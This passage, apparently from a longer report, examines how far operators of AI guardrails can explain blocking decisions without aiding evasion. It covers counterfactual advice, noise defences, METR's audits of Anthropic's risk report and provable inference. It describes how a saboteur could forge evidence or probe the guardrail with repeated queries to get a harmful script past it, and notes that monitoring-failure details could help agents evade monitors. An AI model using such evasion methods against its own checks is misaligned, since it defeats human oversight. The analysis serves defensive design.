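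For the shop's script, the line about the missing backup meets all four conditions if the predictor only looks for a file with the right name and date. The other two lines don't meet them, because the employee cannot easily change the number of inactive customers, and correcting the mistake with empty purchase dates makes the script safer. The shop therefore has a case for withholding only the line about the backup. It could also stop relying on the file's name and date, which are a loose proxy, and test whether the backup restores the data. Cofone and Strandburg recommend this kind of repair in general. In their example, a software company screens applicants by their magazine subscriptions but would do better to look at their grades, which are harder to fake and which it can safely disclose.

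They also think that complicated models are harder to game, because people would have to coordinate changes to many features. Disclosing the features without their weights would then help accountability while doing little to help people game the model. They point to Canadian banks, which disclose how they assess mortgage risk. The banks use income, employment and liquid assets, which applicants can't readily manipulate.

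Several of these arguments are weaker for guardrails than for banks. Cofone and Strandburg expect falsified data to be a minor problem because decision-makers can rely on third parties, but much of a guardrail's input comes from the user. Their point about complexity depends on people being unable to try again. They also wrote in 2019 that models which learn from raw, unlabelled data were rarely used for the kinds of decision they discussed. A guardrail built on a language model is one of these, and may have no list of features to disclose.

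The cost condition is also harder to apply to sabotage. Cofone and Strandburg compare the effort of gaming with the value of a better decision, which can be roughly estimated in money for a loan or a job. They quote the legal scholar William Stuntz, who wrote in 2006 that most criminals are easy to outwit but that the most dangerous terrorists are "smart and well-motivated". Such a person may make an effort that would deter any borrower.

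Cofone and Strandburg are most persuasive about the motives of those who ask for secrecy. A decision-maker with weak proxies has a real gaming problem, but it also has good reason to hide how weak its proxies are. Its claim that disclosure would lead to gaming can therefore be both true and an excuse. Strandburg told NYU Law that she and Cofone felt people sometimes used the argument to avoid a debate about trade secrecy. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) treats the same concern as what economists call a principal-agent problem, which arises when someone who acts on behalf of others has interests of their own.

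Outsiders cannot tell a sincere claim from a self-serving one by its wording, so the burden of proof matters a great deal. The Dutch state asked a court to accept that citizens would adjust their conduct, without showing which indicators they could fake or how easily. An operator seeking to meet the stricter standard of the platform-to-business regulation would have to be specific. For example, the shop could show a reviewer that an employee can forge a backup file in two minutes, that the forged file lowers the score from 0.34 to 0.09, and that checking for a real backup would take longer than the business can wait. If it could not show that checking would take too long, it should fix the check and tell the employee about the backup.

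## Partial explanations and how well they protect

The online shop gives a partial explanation if it withholds only the line about the missing backup. A decision-maker also gives one if it announces a set of possible rules, as does a company that lets a court decide what a claimant may read. An operator can also steer users towards the changes it prefers, name only the causes of harm, make the details less precise, or explain more to some people than to others. These measures protect different things, and one that makes a predictor hard to copy may do nothing to stop someone from forging a backup file.

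### Advice chosen by the decision-maker

A bank that turns down a loan applicant could usually suggest several changes that would win approval, and some would make repayment likelier than others. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2020), in *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior*, treat the choice of suggestion as a game:

1. The decision-maker settles on a policy and on a set of at most k suggested profiles, all of which it would approve. A profile is a combination of feature values, such as an income bracket and a level of debt.
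2. Each rejected person receives one suggestion from the set, without seeing the policy or anyone else's suggestion.
3. The person makes the change if approval is worth at least as much to them as the change costs. Otherwise they change nothing.

The decision-maker gains P(y = 1 | x) − γ from each approval, where P(y = 1 | x) is the probability of a good outcome, such as repayment, for someone with profile x, and γ is the probability above which approval benefits the decision-maker. Among the suggestions a person would be willing to follow, the decision-maker picks the one with the highest probability of a good outcome, which may not be the easiest. An applicant who could get the loan by cutting card debt by 5% may hear only that a cut of 20% would be enough. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez defend this by arguing that the larger improvement probably serves the applicant better in the long run.

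Without the limit k, an adversary could pose as many kinds of applicant and reverse-engineer the policy from the suggestions. Finding the best set of k suggestions is NP-hard, but a greedy method guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible utility. It starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds whichever suggestion raises the decision-maker's utility most. The guarantee holds because a suggestion never adds more utility to a larger set than it would have added to a smaller one.

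For example, suppose the shop has 100 blocked scripts and may use two suggestions. One suggestion would repair 60 scripts. Two others would repair 50 each, with no overlap between them, and each shares 30 scripts with the first. The greedy method picks the first suggestion, and either of the others then adds only 20, for a total of 80. The best pair is the two that repair 50 each, which together would repair all 100.

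Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez simulated applicants' responses using real data on loans and credit cards. With 400 possible loan profiles and only 20 suggestions, the greedy method gave the lender more utility than offering no suggestions, and more than suggestions chosen to require little effort from applicants. In another test, some applicants also received a second suggestion at random, as if from a friend, and followed whichever suited them better. A version of the method that chose the policy and the suggestions together kept a clear advantage even when sharing was common.

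On the credit card data, with good suggestions alone, most of the people who changed their features became no more likely to pay. More of them improved when the lender chose its policy and suggestions together. This policy is stricter because it rejects some people who would be profitable customers but could reach an even better profile with acceptable effort. A guardrail designed this way would block some scripts it had rated safe enough, to make their authors improve them.

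All of this assumes that P(y | x) stays the same after people respond. Under that assumption, someone who acquires the profile of a good borrower becomes as likely to repay as people who had that profile all along, so every change counts as genuine improvement. Hardt and colleagues' standard model assumes instead that every change is gaming. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez acknowledge that P(y | x) is likely to change in practice.

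A modest amount of forgery could turn good advice into bad. Suppose that 95% of past scripts with a recent backup file did no harm, compared with 60% of those without one, and that approval pays if at least 90% are harmless. The shop advises authors to make a backup. If scripts with forged files are harmless only 60% of the time, the shop loses money on this advice once more than one in seven of the people who follow it forge the file. The greedy method also favours suggestions that many people can follow and that look good in past data, and a feature that is easy to fake meets both conditions.

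The user learns one plan that would pass. This plan often lies well beyond the decision boundary, so it reveals less about a linear rule than the nearest counterfactual does. But limiting suggestions does not limit verdicts, so anyone who could submit all 400 loan profiles would learn the whole policy from the approvals and rejections alone. The suggestion also gives rejected applicants little help in contesting the decision. It does not show which facts counted against them, and a person told to cut their debt by 20% has no way to find out that 5% would have been enough.

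### Advice that is safe for the person who receives it

Explanations can also hurt honest people by leading them to make changes that cost more than they gain. Vo, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning*, study this with the example of a driver who wants a lower risk score from a car insurer. The driver sees a simplified model f in place of the insurer's real model g. Starting from features x₀, the driver is safe from bad surprises, whatever the costs of changing, only if

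f(x₀) − f(x) ≤ g(x₀) − g(x)

for every change x that would really lower the score. In other words, the simplified model must never exaggerate the benefit of a change.

Common kinds of explanation do not guarantee this. Vo and colleagues ran a simulation with the score g(x) = x⁴ − x² + 1. A person at x = 0.5 has a score of 0.81, and a straight-line explanation fitted at that point would show the score falling by 0.5 for each unit increase in x. If a change of d units has a cost of 0.25d², the person moves to x = 1.5, expecting the drop in score to exceed the cost by 0.25, but the score rises to 3.81.

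In a simulation of 100 people, 95% ended up worse off after relying on LIME's linear approximation, and 49% did after relying on a second-order Taylor expansion, which also includes the curvature at the starting point. The simulation used a single invented, strongly curved function, so it shows that such explanations can mislead people but not how often they do.

Vo and colleagues recommend telling people about a specific action and the score it would bring, as counterfactual explanations do. A person who knows both can decline if the action isn't worthwhile. Nobody in the simulation ended up worse off, even when the recommendations were random. This result follows almost directly from the assumption that people either take the advice or stay as they are.

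A second theorem assumes that people who look alike to the decision-maker and receive the same explanation also respond alike. Under that assumption, recommendations can bring about any set of responses that another method could bring about without hurting anyone. An operator who wants to guide users without misleading them therefore loses nothing by giving only recommendations. But the theorem accounts only for the score and the burden of changing. A recommended action may not help someone who wants to show that the original score was wrong.

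In these theorems, "non-harmful" means that the recipient does not lose. Explanations that reliably help the recipient are dangerous when the recipient is malicious. Suppose a saboteur learns from an explanation that a file with the right name and today's date would lower the score to 0.09. The saboteur can then forge the file without risking a failed attempt that somebody might notice. A misleading attribution could have led the saboteur to make several failed attempts, but it would also have wasted honest employees' time.

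A saboteur might also follow only part of the advice. Vo and colleagues assume that people either follow it or do nothing, and they justify this with examples from insurance and credit, where trying other changes is expensive or restricted. But resubmitting a script takes little effort. The saboteur could start from the recommended plan and undo parts of it, as in Lowd and Meek's search, until only the changes that disguise the sabotage remained.

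So the protection has to come from what the shop recommends. If it recommends deleting 10,000 records instead of 50,000, a saboteur who wants all 50,000 gone gains nothing by following the recommendation.

### Reasons limited to causes of harm

That recommendation works because the number of deleted records is a cause of harm. In the causal framework of Miller and colleagues, only changes to causes can improve the outcome. The shop could therefore give only causes as reasons and tell the employee, "If this script deleted the wrong records, you could not restore them." An honest employee would then make sure the records can be restored. The message leaves out the file name and date that the guardrail checks, so a saboteur would have to work out how to disguise the script without help.

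The protection is incomplete because a guardrail never directly measures the ability to restore data. It relies on evidence of that ability, such as a file or a log entry, which people can forge just as they can forge a proxy. An employee who reads about restoring records will probably guess that some trace of a backup matters. Naming only the cause makes forgery harder to plan, but a better check is needed to make it harder to carry out.

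Sometimes no honest reason of this kind exists. The shop's linear predictor blocked scripts whose score, 3c + 4p, was above 15. A script that deletes 10,000 records (c = 1) and has 500 warnings in its log (p = 5) scores 23. Even if it deleted nothing, it would score 20 and still be blocked. Advising its author to delete fewer records would be useless and would hide the real reason for the block, which is the log. If every reason had to name a cause, the shop would have to notice such cases and then repair the predictor or send the script to a person.

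The shop also has to know what the causes are, which is the difficulty Miller and colleagues identified. They proved that a method for finding rules that encourage improvement could also be used to find causes. Suppose the method takes past data and how hard each feature is to change, and always either finds such a rule or reports that none exists. If people can change only feature X, a rule can exist only if changing X changes the outcome, so the answer reveals whether X is a cause. Running the method on a series of problems like this would uncover the whole causal structure.

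Giving one good reason is easier than designing a whole rule because the shop needs to know only one cause that applies to the script. It can also learn causes by watching what people do. In *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020), a decision-maker that doesn't know which features matter finds out from people's responses to its rule. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) describes other work that treats published rules as natural experiments, but notes that this work is limited to regression, which predicts quantities rather than verdicts.

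Both approaches require the decision-maker to observe outcomes after people respond, and with a guardrail these can be observed only for the plans it lets through. The shop can test a script more directly by running it on a copy of the database, with and without a proposed change, and comparing the damage. A lender can't run a comparable test on an applicant. The shop's test would still miss harm that depends on how people react, such as customers leaving after they hear about a lost order history.

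Naming a cause that the guardrail actually relied on puts the user in a good position to contest the block. An employee who is told that the records could not be restored can show that they can be. Naming the cause provides more accountability than a steering suggestion does, and it reveals less about the check than a full attribution would.

### Noise and privacy protection

Another option is to blur the usual explanation. Oksuz and colleagues reviewed tests of such measures and found that each measure protects either the model, the records used to train it, or the input a user has just submitted. The results look contradictory unless one sorts them by what each measure protects.

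Several of the measures use differential privacy, which adds randomness so that no single record has much influence on the output. Adding or removing one record can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 1.11 when ε = 0.1.

| Measure | Asset it is meant to protect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Differentially private counterfactuals | The model, against copying | Copies became less faithful, moving towards the level attackers reached without counterfactuals |
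| Simple perturbation of attributions | The model, against copying | Attack accuracy changed by 0.49 percentage points on house numbers and 0.65 on colour photographs |
| Clipping, masking and noise on explanations | Training records, against an attacker who wants to know whether a record was included | Leakage fell by 46.5% to 95%, with an average loss of usefulness of at most 3.3% |
| Noise on displayed probabilities (MemGuard) | Training records, as above | Attacks that used the explanations still worked well |

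The private counterfactuals protected the model and kept some of their value as advice, but they did not stop attackers from deriving their own explanations from predictions. The simple perturbation failed because a visible change can still leave intact most of the structure that a copying attack uses.

The figures of 46.5% to 95% are the most impressive in the table, but they are for protecting training records and don't show that the predictor is any harder to copy. This protection could matter to the shop if it had trained its predictor on incident reports, since a colleague might use the explanations to find out whose mistakes were in them. Training the whole model with differential privacy has the same limitation, because an attacker can still copy the model's behaviour.

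A defence can fail if it protects only one of the outputs that users see. MemGuard adds noise to the displayed probabilities, but attackers who also saw feature attributions scored between 0.872 and 0.885 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If a service adds fresh noise to every answer, an attacker can reduce the noise to a tenth by requesting the same explanation 100 times and averaging the results. Oksuz and colleagues point out that researchers often test these defences only against attackers who don't adapt in this way.

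None of these tests measured evasion, and noise may do little to prevent it. In the shop's original example, the missing backup added 0.25 to the score, while the next two factors added 0.04 and 0.03. If the shop added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each figure, the missing backup would still rank first more than 99% of the time. Noise large enough to hide this factor from someone trying to evade the predictor would also hide it from the honest employee.

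Blurred advice may also be wrong. The nearest counterfactual for the shop's script with 50,000 records and 300 warnings was (3.56, 1.08), exactly on the boundary. An error of 0.3 in each figure could turn it into (3.86, 1.38), which scores about 17, so an employee who followed the advice would be blocked again. Someone who wants to contest a decision likewise cannot tell which of the disputed figures are real.

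### Fuller explanations for some people

An operator can give good explanations to fewer people instead of making every explanation worse. According to Oksuz and colleagues, a 2025 review of privacy research recommended basing a person's access to explanations on their role. Verifying users' identities also makes it harder for an attacker to get around query limits by opening many accounts.

Verification helps most if it lowers the share of malicious users among those who receive explanations. Suppose again that one blocked plan in 1,000 is malicious, and that an explanation saves an honest user $100 but raises a malicious plan's chance of success by five percentage points. If a successful attack would cost $10 million, each explanation adds $500 in expected harm, so the shop should withhold explanations. If only one in 10,000 blocked plans from verified users is malicious, the expected harm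 falls to $50, and the shop should give those users explanations.

But verifying people's identities doesn't reveal their intentions, and the shop's saboteur is an employee with a valid account. The most verification can do about insiders is leave a record that a particular person read about the backup and submitted a forged one an hour later, which might deter someone who fears being caught.

Stored explanations also need protection. Attributions can reveal the input they explain, exactly so for a linear model. In the shop's linear example, the average script was (2, 1), the weights were 3 and 4, and the attributions for one script were +9 and +8. Anyone who knows the averages and weights can calculate that the script was (2 + 9/3, 1 + 8/4) = (5, 3). Anyone who obtains an explanation kept for reviewers may therefore be able to work out a confidential plan. Oksuz and colleagues recommend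 restricting access to such reports, limiting how long the operator keeps them, and logging who reads them.

If users can appeal to a human reviewer, the operator can use the full reasoning without revealing it to them. The reviewer can ask for evidence of what matters, for example by having the employee restore one table from the backup. A saboteur would learn little from this request that would help with a forgery, because a forged file would fail the test. An honest employee can pass it without knowing what triggered the guardrail.

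Appeals take time, however. In the earlier example, in which a hidden rule blocked 990 harmless plans out of 10,000, reviewing each for 15 minutes would take about 250 hours. There is also little evidence on how well reviewers recognise disguised plans. Users of Claude Code approved 93% of the requests they saw, and a reviewer who hears mostly justified appeals could also start approving appeals out of habit.

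An outside auditor examines the system as a whole. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic published a report arguing that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for the evaluation group METR, using the company's internal version of the report, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

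An auditor with this kind of access can help people who see only the public version. Suppose the withheld passages showed that a company's monitoring was weaker than the public version suggested. The company could have a good reason to withhold them, since details of how monitoring fails might help people or agents evade it, but it could also be hiding them because they are embarrassing. An auditor who had read the passages could warn the public, without publishing them, that they would change a reader's assessment of the monitoring.

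The terms of access determine whether an auditor can give such a warning. Anthropic could veto the review by Jurkovic and colleagues or redact any part of it. According to the review's opening statement, the company redacted nothing, and its feedback led only to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions. But the reviewers relied entirely on the internal report, so they could not check it against Anthropic's own records.

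METR had much wider access for a second review, published in November, but its redactions mattered more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR disclosed that some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk had been redacted.

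A guardrail could include a similar statement with each block, such as "This decision depends mainly on a check that we do not describe." This reveals almost nothing about the check, but an honest employee would learn from it that fixing the listed faults may not be enough and that an appeal is worthwhile. Without it, an employee who receives two of three reasons may spend a day correcting both faults and then find that the script is still blocked.

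Auditors protect the public only as far as they are independent and have enough time. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to the companies it assesses, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR discloses such ties and accepts no payment from the companies for its work. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six researchers cannot audit a whole AI laboratory. Auditing a shop's guardrail is a far smaller job, but the same problem of independence arises if the shop hires the auditor and can dismiss them.

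### Proving that one rule applied to everyone

Even a thorough audit leaves open whether the operator runs the predictor that the auditor examined. It could show the auditor one version and use another, or apply a harsher rule to some users. Cryptography offers a way to exclude this without publishing the rule:

1. The operator combines the rule with a long random number and puts both through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. It publishes the string, called a commitment.
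2. Nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the rule, and the operator cannot feasibly find a different rule that gives the same string.
3. With each verdict, the operator supplies a zero-knowledge proof. This is a piece of data which shows that the committed rule gives this verdict for this input, and which reveals nothing else about the rule.
4. The user checks the proof against the published string. If everybody checks against the same string, the same rule judged them all.

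The user learns that the operator followed its rule, but not what the rule is or whether it is any good. A rule that blocked every script from one office would still produce valid proofs. The method is more useful with an audit, because the auditor can read the committed rule in private and users can then verify that the operator is using that rule.

The same technique could guarantee that a partial explanation is true. A counterfactual is another input, so the operator can prove that the committed rule would approve it. CK, the Austrian woman refused a phone contract, received an explanation of her credit score that contradicted the actual assessment. If the company had been required to prove that its explanation matched a committed rule, it could not have given her a false one. Proving an attribution would take more computation, since some methods run the model many times to produce one.

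Until recently, such proofs were far too slow for large language models. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that commits to a model's weights and proves that this model produced a reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a test on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. The commitment took 39 minutes and covered about 16 million requests. The prover handled about 110 tokens (pieces of words) per second on one graphics processor, and a user could check the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens in 17 to 21 seconds. An earlier system needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

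Each proof took roughly 70 to 95 times as much processor time as running the model normally. That would be too much computing for a company with millions of users, but a shop that checks 10,000 short scripts a year could prove every verdict with about 26 hours of computing. A larger operator could save every input and prove only the verdicts that users challenge. It wouldn't know in advance which verdicts users would challenge, so it would have to apply the committed rule every time.

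FlashProve still has limits that matter for a guardrail. It handles at most 1,024 tokens, too few for a long script and the policy it has to satisfy. It also proves the output of a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and no random sampling. The output of a model running normally could differ slightly, which might reverse the verdict on a script that scores 0.099 against a threshold of 0.10. The proof hides the model's weights but not its architecture, and Infobae notes Anthropic's warning that the time taken to produce a proof might leak information about the weights.

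A commitment does not reduce what users learn from verdicts, and it may help a saboteur who is testing disguises. As long as the published string stays the same, the saboteur knows that the rule has not changed and that the results of earlier attempts still hold.
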